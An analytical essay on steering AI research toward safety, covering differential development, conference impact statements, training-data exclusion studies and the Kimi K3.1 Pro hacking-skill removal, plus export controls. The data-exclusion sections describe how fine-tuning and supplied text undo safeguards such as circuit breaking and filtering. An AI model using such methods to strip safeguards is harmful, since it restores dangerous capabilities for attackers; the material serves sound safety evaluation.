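Ren and colleagues want researchers to aim for "differential safety progress", or improvements that help safety more than they help everything else. The idea goes back to "differential technological development", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *Existential Risks* (2002). He doubted that anyone could permanently stop a profitable technology, but thought that people could influence the order in which technologies arrive. He argued that they should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies.

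Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the proposal in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They describe three kinds of technology worth advancing. Safety technologies make a risky technology less dangerous, defensive technologies protect society from it, and substitutes provide the same benefit at lower risk, as wind power does when it replaces coal. To apply the principle, somebody has to recognise early which technologies reduce risk and be able to change when they are developed.

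The important measure is the time between the arrival of a dangerous AI system and the arrival of adequate safeguards. Suppose the system would arrive in 120 months and the safeguards in 126. That would leave six months without protection.

- A method that brings the safeguards forward by four months and the system by one cuts the gap to three months.
- A method that brings both forward by four months leaves the gap at six.
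- A method that brings the system forward by four months and the safeguards by one widens the gap to nine.

In 2017 RLHF looked like the first kind of method, but its critics think it turned out to be the third. If the critic's figures are right, ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward by 8–16 weeks, and at least 4–8 of those weeks were due to RLHF. To be worth it, the research would then have had to bring safeguards forward by more than that. On Christiano's figures, a few days might be enough. Both sides estimated how much RLHF had sped up AI, but neither gave a figure for the safeguards, so neither made the comparison that the principle requires.

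The case also shows a difficulty with the principle itself, because the safety methods that spread most easily are often the ones that speed up capabilities most. Ouyang and colleagues point out that companies may not adopt a safety method that makes their models worse or more expensive, a drawback known as the alignment tax. RLHF spread partly because its alignment tax was so low. But a method that customers will pay for also attracts investment, which speeds up capabilities. A test for sycophancy does little to sell a chatbot, which makes it a better candidate for differential development but gives companies less reason to adopt it. OpenAI made such a test part of its release process only after a public embarrassment.

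This suggests a rough rule for funders of safety research, which is to ask whether a company would soon pay for the work anyway. If so, as was probably true of RLHF by 2022, their money changes little. It can do more for tests and defences that protect people other than the paying customer, although someone may then have to make companies use them.

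## Impact statements: asking researchers to predict the effects of their methods

To favour protective research over dangerous research, people have to predict what the research will lead to. Machine-learning papers rarely contained such predictions before 2020. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) examined the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, another leading conference, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Several of these researchers also worked on the study of surveillance patents.

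They found that 15 of the 100 papers gave reasons why the project met a need of society, only four of them rigorously. Another 17 named a need without explaining the connection, and 68 named none. One paper discussed possible harm, one mentioned it without discussion, and 98 did not mention it. Many more papers praised technical qualities, such as performance (96 papers), generalization (89) and efficiency (84). Generalization usually means working well beyond the original tests, so the field rewards a quality that makes a method's uses hard to foresee.

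A reader of these highly cited papers would have learned almost nothing about what could go wrong. Such papers aren't typical, though, and their authors may have thought about harm but left it out for lack of space.

### One year of compulsory statements

In early 2020 NeurIPS announced that every paper submitted that year had to include a section on its broader impact, good and bad. (People were discussing this rule when Redmon announced that he had left computer vision.) The section didn't count towards the page limit, and reviewers could refer a paper to a team of ethics experts.

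*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that NeurIPS sent mixed signals about how a statement could affect a paper's acceptance. NeurIPS promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement, but also warned that it might reject papers on ethical grounds. From the start, it let researchers write that the discussion was not applicable if their work was very theoretical, or so general that they foresaw no particular application.

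The compulsory section lasted one year. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers of the 2021 conference consulted authors, who wanted more guidance and more flexibility. The organisers replaced the section with a checklist, which included a question on whether authors had discussed potential negative impacts. Authors could put the discussion anywhere in the paper, but it now counted towards the page limit. They got an extra page to make up for this and other new requirements, but they could use it for anything, including another experiment instead of a discussion of harm.

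### What the 2020 statements contained

Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. The shortest read "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, was 4,337 words. OpenAI's team for that paper included people whose main job was to analyse risks such as misuse and unfairness.

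To count the authors who opted out, the researchers treated any statement of more than 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter ones. They counted 185 opt-outs, or 10% of all papers. This includes 45 of the 74 statements they found ambiguous. A stricter or looser reading of those 74 could have given a figure from 7% to 11%, a much smaller range than the differences between subjects.

| Main subject of the paper | Opted out | Average length in words |
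|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 10% | 169 |

Optimization includes the procedures that train neural networks, which are among the most general methods. Even in this area, three-quarters of authors wrote something for the impact statement, although NeurIPS had told them they might not need to.

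Neither team published a direct count of how often authors named a harm. Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms instead, which they call a crude proxy. The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and 80% of statements had at least one synonym of "negative". A statement can say that the work could help hospitals without using a synonym of "positive", and an author can write "negative impacts" without naming any.

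In the impact statements, "privacy" appeared 403 times, "medical" 238 times and "surveillance" 79 times, so at most about 4% of papers used the word "surveillance". Statements in computer-vision papers averaged 166 words, compared with 223 in language-processing papers, excluding the GPT-3 paper. This difference is perhaps surprising, since many vision papers involve data about people.

Nanayakkara and colleagues read fewer statements, but more closely. They took a random sample and stopped at 300, when further statements added few new themes. Bias or fairness came up in 24% of the statements, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10%, and jobs and fake media in about 6% each. These figures count both harms and benefits, since an author who mentions privacy may be promising to protect it. Efficiency came up in 30%, often as a technical advantage, with no explanation of how it would affect anyone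 outside the laboratory.

The statements varied widely in how specific they were. One team discussed what its work could mean for parole decisions. Another conceded that people might apply any reinforcement learning method to military activities and added, "Our work is no exception." About 64% of statements mentioned who might be affected, though sometimes in terms as broad as "healthcare". Only 10% mentioned timing, and rarely in more detail than separating immediate effects from later ones.

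One team argued that its method only improved on existing abilities and was therefore unlikely to make misuse easier. This is the replaceability argument on a small scale, and it may well be true of that paper. But if 50 teams in a row each make a method 5% better, each can make the same argument, even though the final version is more than 11 times as good as the original.

Researchers who did theoretical work disagreed about whether theory has consequences. In 27 of the 300 statements, they said or implied that their work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences because it was theoretical. In 30 others, they called their work theoretical but still described possible or indirect effects, such as better tools to stop private information from leaking.

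### A generator, an optimiser and a direct path

NeurIPS still uses a checklist, and in 2026 it rejects papers that lack one without reviewing them. Authors answer "Yes", "No" or "N/A" on whether they discuss both positive and negative impacts, and justify the answer in a sentence or two. The conference publishes the answers with accepted papers. "No" and "N/A" are generally not grounds for rejection.

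The conference expects many papers to be foundational, but its guidelines ask authors to say so when their work has "a direct path to any negative applications". For example, a team that improves generative models may reasonably point out that people could use them to make deepfakes for disinformation, but a team with "a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks" need not mention that people could use it to train deepfake models faster.

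The NeurIPS checklist has included this contrast since its first version in 2021. It used to add that "being foundational does not imply that research has no societal impacts". This reminder was still in the 2022 version but is missing from the 2026 one. ICML's *Research Ethics* makes a similar exception for general-purpose methods that people apply in "unforeseeable or speculative ways". ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for language-processing conferences, also expects many papers to be foundational, but encourages authors to discuss risks if they see "a path" to them, direct or indirect.

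The distinction makes sense because a warning about deepfakes in every paper on optimisers would give readers no reason to worry about one optimiser more than another, and they would soon skip it.

But the distinction depends on how easily an author can name a harm, not on how large the harm is. Suppose training a model to imitate one person's face costs $100. One team improves the pictures slightly without changing the cost, while another publishes a general training method that cuts it to $1. The second team will probably cause more deepfakes, but only the first can point to a direct path from its work to harm. LoRA is close to a real example of the second case. Under the 2026 guidelines, Hu and colleagues could have defended answering "N/A" because LoRA is a general fine-tuning method, although most of Civitai's celebrity models later relied on it.

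Some papers also fall on both sides of the line. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) is about generative models, but it offers mathematical guarantees about them rather than better pictures. The researchers answered "Yes" to the question about impacts and explained that they had no concerns because the work is mostly theoretical. That seems a fair judgement, but it means that being about generative models isn't enough to place a paper on one side of the line. The line works for a new deepfake generator and for a faster way to do the calculus behind training, but it works badly for methods in between, such as LoRA.

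The NeurIPS code of ethics sets a wider standard, since a use can be foreseeable without being direct. It asks researchers to consider foreseeable situations in which their technology could injure or kill people, including through misuse. The code also excludes research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, but this exclusion doesn't apply to a general method, which has no such goal even if weapon makers benefit from it.

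### How authors answer now

Recent papers with the NeurIPS checklist show how much room authors have. The following examples can't show how common each answer is.

*From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (2026) answers "N/A" because the work is theoretical and has no specific field of application. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) also answers "N/A", explaining that the researchers know of no direct path to any particular impact beyond "the generic effects of progress in learning theory". *ModHiFi* (2025) answers "No" for almost the same reason, in nearly the words of the guidelines. The paper on diffusion models answers "Yes" but also reports no harm to discuss. Since researchers have used all three answers to report this, counting the answers alone would reveal very little.

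According to the guidelines, "N/A" means that the work has no impact on society, good or bad, but authors don't always seem to mean this. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) answers "N/A" but adds that it discusses practical benefits and no harms. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) also discusses only benefits but answers "No", which fits the guidelines better.

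In *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*, Dening, Kavak and colleagues (2026) compared methods for predicting the time until an event such as a patient's death. They found that a standard test can wrongly pass a model's probabilities as reliable when the outcomes of many patients are unknown. When asked about the impact of their work, they answered "N/A" because they saw no direct link to harm. Taken literally, this means the work has no benefits either, although a hospital would want to know about the flaw in the test.

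*Queries Knew More Than We Thought* (2026) gives a weaker excuse. The paper is about segmentation, the task of marking which pixels belong to each object. The researchers answer "No" because any impact would "depend on downstream segmentation deployments". This is true, but Redmon and colleagues could have written the same about YOLO in 2015, when it could already find people in live video.

Other papers on general methods do discuss harm. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) warns that somebody might cite its mathematical bounds as proof that a system reasons reliably, instead of testing the system on the task in question. The bounds depend on assumptions, and the researchers checked them only on a number puzzle. The warning is useful because it names a mistake that a particular kind of reader might make and can avoid. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*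 (2026), on a method for training language models, also has a section on both positive and negative impacts.

ICML still requires a separate impact statement, but offers a standard text that authors may copy word for word. It says that the work aims to advance machine learning and has many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML intends this text for papers whose implications are already well established in the field. It is more truthful than "N/A" because it says there are potential consequences. But because the conference wrote it, a reader can't tell how much thought an author who copied it gave to those consequences. ICML encourages authors to check whether they have more to say, and notes that the statement will be visible if a reviewer flags the paper for ethics review.

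### When is silence justified?

Researchers who leave an impact statement blank aren't necessarily lazy. The Collingridge dilemma seems to excuse them, since nobody can foresee a technology's effects early on. If learning theorists invented a harmful application just to fill the space, their statement would be less accurate than a blank one.

Researchers can often predict something useful without knowing the final application. In 2021, the LoRA team knew that their method let people store a customised version of a model in a file thousands of times smaller than the original. Without foreseeing specific sites such as Civitai, they could have predicted that many more versions would circulate and that the company behind the original would have trouble keeping track of them. For a general method, asking what becomes easier, and for whom, is probably more productive than asking for a list of applications.

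Authors should also mention related uses that already exist. In 2015 people were already using cameras to watch streets, so surveillance was a foreseeable use of a fast object detector. Nobody could have been expected to foresee in 2017 that hundreds of millions of people would ask a system derived from a translation model about their health, so omitting that use was much more reasonable than omitting surveillance.

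It is hard to judge from a short statement how much effort a researcher put into it. Abuhamad and Rheault surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS in 2020. Ashurst and colleagues report that the vast majority of those surveyed had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one. Two hours is very little time to predict the effects of a language model that millions of people might use, though it may be plenty for a theorem about convergence.

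Impact statements also face the other half of Collingridge's dilemma, because they tend to come late. Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded that most authors probably wrote their statements near the end of a project, since the statements described finished work. This was partly because NeurIPS announced the rule when many projects were already well advanced. By the end of a project, the method exists, the authors want to publish it, and readers receive it along with the warning. No one can yet know most of the method's effects, but the project's direction is already hard to change.

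Conferences could also ask researchers about the effects of their methods years after publication. NeurIPS, for example, gives an award to influential papers from about ten years before, and it could ask the winners to report what people had done with their methods. These reports wouldn't let anyone withdraw a method, but researchers writing new impact statements could learn from them which kinds of prediction tend to come true.

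### What statements cost and what they might change

Impact statements take little time to write. At two hours each, the 1,898 statements from 2020 would have taken about 3,800 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person. Statements for rejected papers add to this, but the total is small compared with the time spent on the research, and even a few better decisions could make up for it.

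The rule clearly led more researchers to write about how their work might affect society. Of the 100 influential papers from before the rule, 98 contained nothing about possible harm, whereas in 2020 about 90% of all papers included at least an attempt at an impact statement. These figures come from different samples and measure different things, since an impact statement may mention only benefits. In the survey of 50 researchers, 16% had also asked somebody for outside help. Supporters hope that thinking about impact becomes a habit, so that researchers consider misuse when they choose their next project. Statements also give ethics reviewers something to examine, and a conference can learn from them which issues its members tend to overlook.

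Authors have an incentive not to be candid, though, because naming a serious harm may prompt an ethics review and writing "N/A" usually doesn't. NeurIPS tells reviewers for its 2026 evaluations and datasets track that authors "should be rewarded rather than punished" for being open about negative impact. But reviewers mostly judge the technical work, and it isn't clear how much a frank paragraph would raise a paper's score.

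Employers may also discourage candour. In 2020, 39% of papers had at least one author from a company, and a researcher at an advertising company has good reason to say little about how better ad targeting affects privacy. Ashurst and colleagues warn that bias from a few prolific institutions could have a large effect, since five of them contributed to over 28% of the papers.

Another objection is that expertise in optimization doesn't help anyone predict how police forces or teenagers will behave. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite the worry that the predictions may be closer to "speculative fiction" than to useful warnings. They mention involving the people a technology is likely to affect, which makes sense for a parole algorithm, but it's hard to see whom the inventor of an optimizer should involve.

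Even a correct warning does little if nobody acts on it. In 24% of the 300 statements, authors indicated who should deal with a problem, such as practitioners, companies, policymakers or other researchers. In another 7%, they recommended action without suggesting who should take it. Asking practitioners to be careful makes no one in particular responsible, and most practitioners who download the code will never read the warning.

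The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, tried to address some of these weaknesses in its 2021 advice on responsible publication. It recommended that the heads of research groups review possible consequences earlier in a project and commend researchers who identify negative ones. It also wanted conferences and journals to review risk separately. An early review has an advantage over a statement in a finished paper because the group can still decide to leave out details, delay a release or keep a model on its own servers. The journal that published the drug-design experiment similarly asked the team to remove many details. But for a general method with no obvious misuse, an early reviewer knows even less about the possible effects than the researchers will know at the end of the project.

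When Nanayakkara and colleagues wrote in 2021, it was still unclear whether impact statements change research. They suggested interviewing researchers and checking whether concerns from one year's statements influenced the next year's projects. Counting how many authors mention privacy isn't enough to tell, because authors may learn what to write without changing what they do.

The *ReGraph* researchers warned about mass surveillance and limited what they released, which is consistent with the impact statement having influenced their decision. But they may have already planned the limited release and simply described it in the statement. Finding out would require knowing what the team intended before it wrote the statement, and conferences don't ask for that.

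## Leaving data out: limiting a model instead of the method

An impact statement does not change a method. Developers who train a model with that method can act more directly through data exclusion, removing chosen material from the training data so that the model lacks a particular ability. YOLO is an accidental example, since Solovei had to retrain a detector whose training data had included no labelled tanks.

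### Same network, different data

The clearest deliberate test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), in which a team from the research group EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several language models from scratch. All were transformers with the same architecture and 6.9 billion parameters, and all trained on 550 billion tokens. For some of them, the team first removed biology texts that could be relevant to weapons. Those models trained on part of the remaining text a second time to reach the same total. Any large difference in what the models know should therefore come from the data.

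The filter has two stages. In the first, a program searched the training data for key terms that a language model had drawn from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. It let about 92% of documents through without further checks, which saved computation because looking up words takes little of it. Documents with at least two of the terms could go on to the second stage, a small classifier that separates sensitive texts from ordinary biology. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation that training the model took.

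The team tried a strict filter and a milder one. The strict filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged. That was 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a short final phase. The milder filter used the classifier in the final phase and removed 5.0% there. The classifier therefore cleared nearly half of the documents flagged in that phase, so the strict filter probably removed a good deal of harmless science.

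The team tested what the models knew with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote to be related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. The test is easy to game, since always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and made a second version in which the model never sees the four answers side by side.

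On the first version, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models with a rival safeguard called circuit breaking. On the second, they did about as well as chance. Filtering didn't noticeably reduce general knowledge, as measured by 53 non-biology subjects from MMLU, a standard exam for language models, and by tests of common sense and reading.

Circuit breaking uses LoRA, the method behind most of Civitai's celebrity models, to train small corrections that disrupt how a network processes harmful subjects. The model still has the knowledge, but the corrections hide it. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the protected models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, which contained nothing about weapons, circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Models whose original training data had been filtered knew no more about the sensitive topics than before the extra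 training.

The team also trained the models further on the sensitive subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models resisted this training better than the others in all but one comparison, and the team estimates that they improve on existing safeguards by more than a factor of ten.

This isn't a large obstacle in absolute terms. Three hundred million tokens is about 0.05% of the models' original training data, and the attack took 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can easily run a few thousand more. They expect good text to be harder to obtain than computing power. WMDP's developers reported spending over $200,000 on its fairly harmless questions and documents, and dangerous material would probably take more expertise to assemble. If that is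 right, the protection lasts only as long as the missing data are scarce.

### What the filter could not do

A model can use a fact it never learned if somebody supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, as a web search might, the models answered well. Adding circuit breaking helped against this, but no defence they tried held up when supplied text was combined with further training.

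They point out that a person who can find the passage could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This argument is convincing when one summary of a paper contains the whole answer, as in their test. It is less convincing for a strong model that can combine a hundred papers and explain them to a beginner.

The models in the study were too weak to settle this. The team trained them only until the unfiltered one scored 50% on the original WMDP-Bio, four points better than always picking the longest answer, so the filter had fairly little knowledge to remove. A larger model might infer more of the missing material from the remaining data, but the experiment doesn't show how much more.

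Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. Two other teams removed toxic and other harmful text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for scientific facts because they are precise and appear in a small share of documents, so a model that never sees those documents doesn't learn them. Being rude or going along with a harmful request takes no precise knowledge, and a model may need examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. This explanation is a hypothesis that fits a handful of experiments.

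The team expected that teaching a model false biology would protect it better than teaching it none, so they had another model rewrite the sensitive documents with errors. Training the filtered models on these documents often raised their test scores instead of lowering them. The team suspects that text resembling biology helped the models guess well on the tests.

All the results come from quiz questions, which measure what a model can recall rather than what somebody could do with it. The team's attacks also show only the minimum that can be recovered, since a better attack might recover more. The team used an existing benchmark as its target, so it didn't have to decide which biology is legitimate, as a company filtering its own data must.

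### Withholding data about viruses

Models trained directly on biological data show a similar effect. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes two. ESM3, which generates proteins, did noticeably worse on virus-related tests when its developers left viral proteins out of the training data. Evo 2 is a language model for genomes, the full genetic sequences of living things and viruses. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, and it did poorly on tasks about viruses that infect humans. The paper also reports that someone who can obtain the missing data can partly undo the exclusion.

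A developer's decision to exclude data protects people only if the data are hard to get. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that governments should control access to the most worrying data before they become widely available to AI developers. More than 100 researchers had endorsed controls on data at a conference for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering.

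The proposal has five tiers. The lowest covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The next covers data from which a model could learn the general make-up of viruses that infect eukaryotes, and the highest covers data on changes that would make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains. The rules would apply only to new data, so existing public data would remain available.

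Controls become stricter with each tier. For data that researchers may copy to their own computers, the controls include physical security keys, tamper-proof access logs and limits on how much one person can download. The most sensitive data would stay in a "trusted research environment", where approved scientists send their programs to the data and only checked results leave. Models trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay there too. OpenSAFELY already gives researchers in England this kind of access to health records, although Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that such services haven't been used to train large AI models.

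Controlling access to data comes closer to steering than excluding the data does, because it can distinguish between users. The absence of viruses from Evo 2's training data hinders a vaccine laboratory as much as someone with bad intentions, whereas an access committee can admit the laboratory and refuse the other applicant. A chemical supplier does something similar when it asks what a customer wants the materials for. Bloomfield and colleagues add that developers can release general models openly with less worry if the most dangerous data are controlled.

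This would slow researchers down and inconvenience them. Laboratories often resist detailed logging because of the paperwork. Software that flags unusual behaviour raises false alarms until it has a good record of normal work, and automatic risk scores can block legitimate projects. Many academics cannot obtain some of the secure hardware. Bloomfield and colleagues want governments to lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, because fast sharing saves lives then. But much of the preparation for an outbreak, such as training a model to help design vaccines, happens before anyone knows which pathogen will cause it.

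The tiers also depend on Bloomfield and colleagues' assumption that a model needs data on how viruses behave, not just their genetic sequences, to acquire the most dangerous abilities. That assumption might be wrong, because some models already predict how successful a virus will be from its genetic sequence alone. If that approach improves, the most worrying data would extend far beyond a narrow class, and Bloomfield and colleagues say the framework would need revising.

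### Kimi K3.1 Pro and its hacking score

The Beijing laboratory Moonshot AI tried leaving data out of a much larger model to limit a different skill. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion parameters, and it released the weights in early November. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot had noticed during later training that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced this to security-related text in the general training data and to security exercises in the reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open release and kept the general programming tasks.

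Moonshot then measured the effect with an in-house test that gives a model up to three attempts to turn a recently disclosed flaw into a working attack. Four of the scores below come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The fifth, for GLM-5.3, comes from ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report on the release of the weights.

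| Model | Tasks solved | Equivalent out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% | 7 |
| GLM-5.3, a rival open-weight model | 57.1% | 12 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

The removal lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points. The released model still scored 47.7 points higher than K3, more than double K3's score. Without the removal, the increase would apparently have been 57.2 points, so on these figures exclusion took away about a sixth of it.

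The difference between the two models is the sum of several changes, so the 47.7 points also shouldn't be read as the effect of general programming skill. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with far more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of work. ITHome reports that Moonshot also replaced some of the attention layers. The removal of security data happened at the same time and had the opposite effect. The scores don't show how much each change contributed.

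The 9.5-point difference comes from a better comparison, between two versions of the same model, but it doesn't isolate a cause either. Moonshot removed text and exercises together, so either removal could account for the whole effect. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* calls the uncut model only "a similar version", which leaves open what replaced the missing exercises. K3.1 Pro also started from K3, so it presumably kept what K3 had learned about security. O'Brien and colleagues avoided that problem by training every model from scratch.

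The test was also probably very small. All five scores match a whole number of tasks solved out of 21, as the last column of the table shows, and no smaller total fits. If there were 21 tasks, the removal made a difference of two. If two equally good models each had a six-in-seven chance of solving any task, and their results were independent, they would differ by two or more tasks about half the time. The two versions of K3.1 Pro faced the same tasks, which makes chance differences somewhat smaller, but the measured effect could still be mostly luck. The ten-task gap between K3 and the released model is much too large to be mostly luck.

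A second test suggests that the new model is far better at hacking than the old one, but only the old model's score clearly comes from outside the company. In July 2026, the British and American government institutes that test AI examined K3 on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 scored 32%. ITHome gives 74.7% for K3.1 Pro in a table that also contains Moonshot's in-house tests, so Moonshot probably supplied the figure, and the test conditions may have differed. These two scores don't show the effect of the removal, which would take an ExploitBench result for the uncut version.

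Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid releasing open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It probably succeeded, since three leading American models score between 83% and 100% on ExploitBench, according to ITHome. But attackers can download DeepSeek's model, which did slightly better than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own test. Neither removing the data nor releasing K3.1 Pro therefore made much difference to what attackers can get.

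### Which abilities depend on which data

Exclusion should work best for knowledge that appears in few documents and that a model can't infer from the rest of its training data, such as an obscure laboratory result. A developer can delete the papers that report the result, and the model will still translate, write poems and pass a chemistry exam. The *Deep Ignorance* results are consistent with this, at least for small models.

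Leaving data out doesn't work for hacking, because a model that repairs programs has to find their flaws, and a flaw that makes a program crash may also let an intruder in. A developer could delete every text containing the word "exploit" and still train a model that analyses code closely, finds what the programmer overlooked and tests different approaches until one works. Customers pay for these skills. The drug company in Raleigh had a related problem, since it needed its toxicity predictor to reject poisons.

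One would expect Moonshot's numbers if most of the ability came from general skill, but also if its filter had missed a lot of security material. Training a large model from scratch without any security texts, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology, could distinguish between these explanations, but it would be extremely expensive for a model of this size.

Leaving data out is also harder to undo when the data are scarce. Pictures of naked people are easy to find, so users of the video generator Wan could restore what its developers had filtered out. Biology data that took specialists years to produce are harder to replace.

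An exclusion that works today may stop working as models improve. Campbell and colleagues found that leaving out sensitive chemical data doesn't stop a model from extrapolating to it. A model that reasons better can reconstruct more of the missing information from the data it has, and one that can search the web can look up facts it never learned. Biology may therefore become more like hacking. A developer would have to repeat the tests for each new model.

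### What defenders lose

People who protect software need much the same abilities as those who attack it. According to The Indian Express, Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A hospital that runs K3.1 Pro on its own computers to look for flaws has the same weakened model as a criminal. If defenders and attackers lose equally, leaving data out resembles the earlier licence that halved both hospital and surveillance projects.

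Criminals and defenders may not lose equally when data is left out. Moonshot's test covers the step from a known flaw to a working attack, which criminals always need. Defenders can often repair a flaw without that step, although a working attack helps them decide which repairs are urgent. If a developer could remove a model's ability to attack but keep its ability to find and fix flaws, leaving data out would favour defenders. Ding and Anderson write in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot combine weaker offensive abilities with better defensive ones, but they give no measurements.

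Defenders may also have access to other models. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview out of general release because of its hacking ability, but has given selected organisations access to it for defensive work. Attackers are more likely to want open-weight models, which they can run and alter in private. CrowdStrike, a security company, found that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. If open models were weak at hacking and approved defenders had strong ones, defenders would have an advantage that leaving data out can't produce alone. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar approach for biology, in which a company trains a model without the sensitive knowledge and then lets trusted users connect it to a database that contains it.

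Such an arrangement favours organisations that the company has heard of. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may never get on the list, and a hospital may not be allowed to send its code to someone else's computers. They can use only the open model, so they are worse off whenever excluding data lowers its score.

Exclusion by one company also achieves little if its rivals don't follow, but some have. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Alibaba kept the weights of its new flagship to itself. China had proposed restrictions on exporting such technology the month before, so the companies may not have been acting purely out of caution. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told them that removing attack material is "a good balance between cost and effectiveness"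 but not perfect. If every new open-weight model were limited in this way, attackers would have to use older ones, which will remain available to anyone who has kept a copy.

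## Export controls and AI laws: what a rule can apply to

A laboratory can leave attack material out of its own model, but it can't make its rivals do the same, as a government can. Officials can enforce a rule only if they can tell when someone breaks it, so the rule must apply to something observable, and preferably something that can also be counted and withheld. Existing laws and proposals apply to five kinds of things.

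| What the rule covers | Can officials observe it? | Can they count it? | Can anyone withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Yes, anyone can read them | No, copies cost nothing | Not after publication |
| Chips | Mostly, at factories and borders | Yes | Yes, few companies make the best ones |
| A model's weights (its trained parameters) | Only if the developer reports or releases them | By size, or by the computation used in training | Yes, until somebody publishes or steals them |
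| A model offered as a service | Through the company that runs it | By users and requests | Yes, within hours |
| Uses | Often not, if they happen inside an office or a police station | Rarely | A court can forbid one that it learns about |

### Published research and the encryption precedent

US export law covers know-how as well as goods, so an engineer can break it by explaining a controlled process to a foreign colleague. But the Export Administration Regulations exclude information that its owner has made public without restricting further sharing, whether in a journal, at an open conference or on a website. They also exclude fundamental research, which is research whose results are ordinarily published and for which the researchers have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. Google's team therefore needed no licence to publish the transformer, and Redmon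 needed none for YOLO.

The exclusion depends on whether researchers make their result public, however dangerous it is. A company may need a licence to share a secret process with a foreign partner, but not after it has posted the process online. This looks backwards as a way to limit harm, but it spares officials from trying to control information that everybody can already read.

In the 1990s the US government tried to control the publication of a method by requiring a licence to put encryption software on the internet. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish a program he had written, and in 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges agreed that the licensing rule violated free speech. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rule in January 2000, before the rehearing. The case therefore left no binding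 precedent, but a licence requirement for publishing training methods would face the same constitutional objection.

### Counting chips and calculations

Chips are much easier to control because they are physical objects that customs officers can inspect, and only a few companies design or manufacture the most advanced ones. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell its best AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) now lets officials consider applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case.

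These controls probably have some effect. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and that no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ by 20 October 2026. But chips are even more general than methods. A shortage slows both cancer laboratories and surveillance companies, unless officials know the final customer and can check that the chips stay with that customer.

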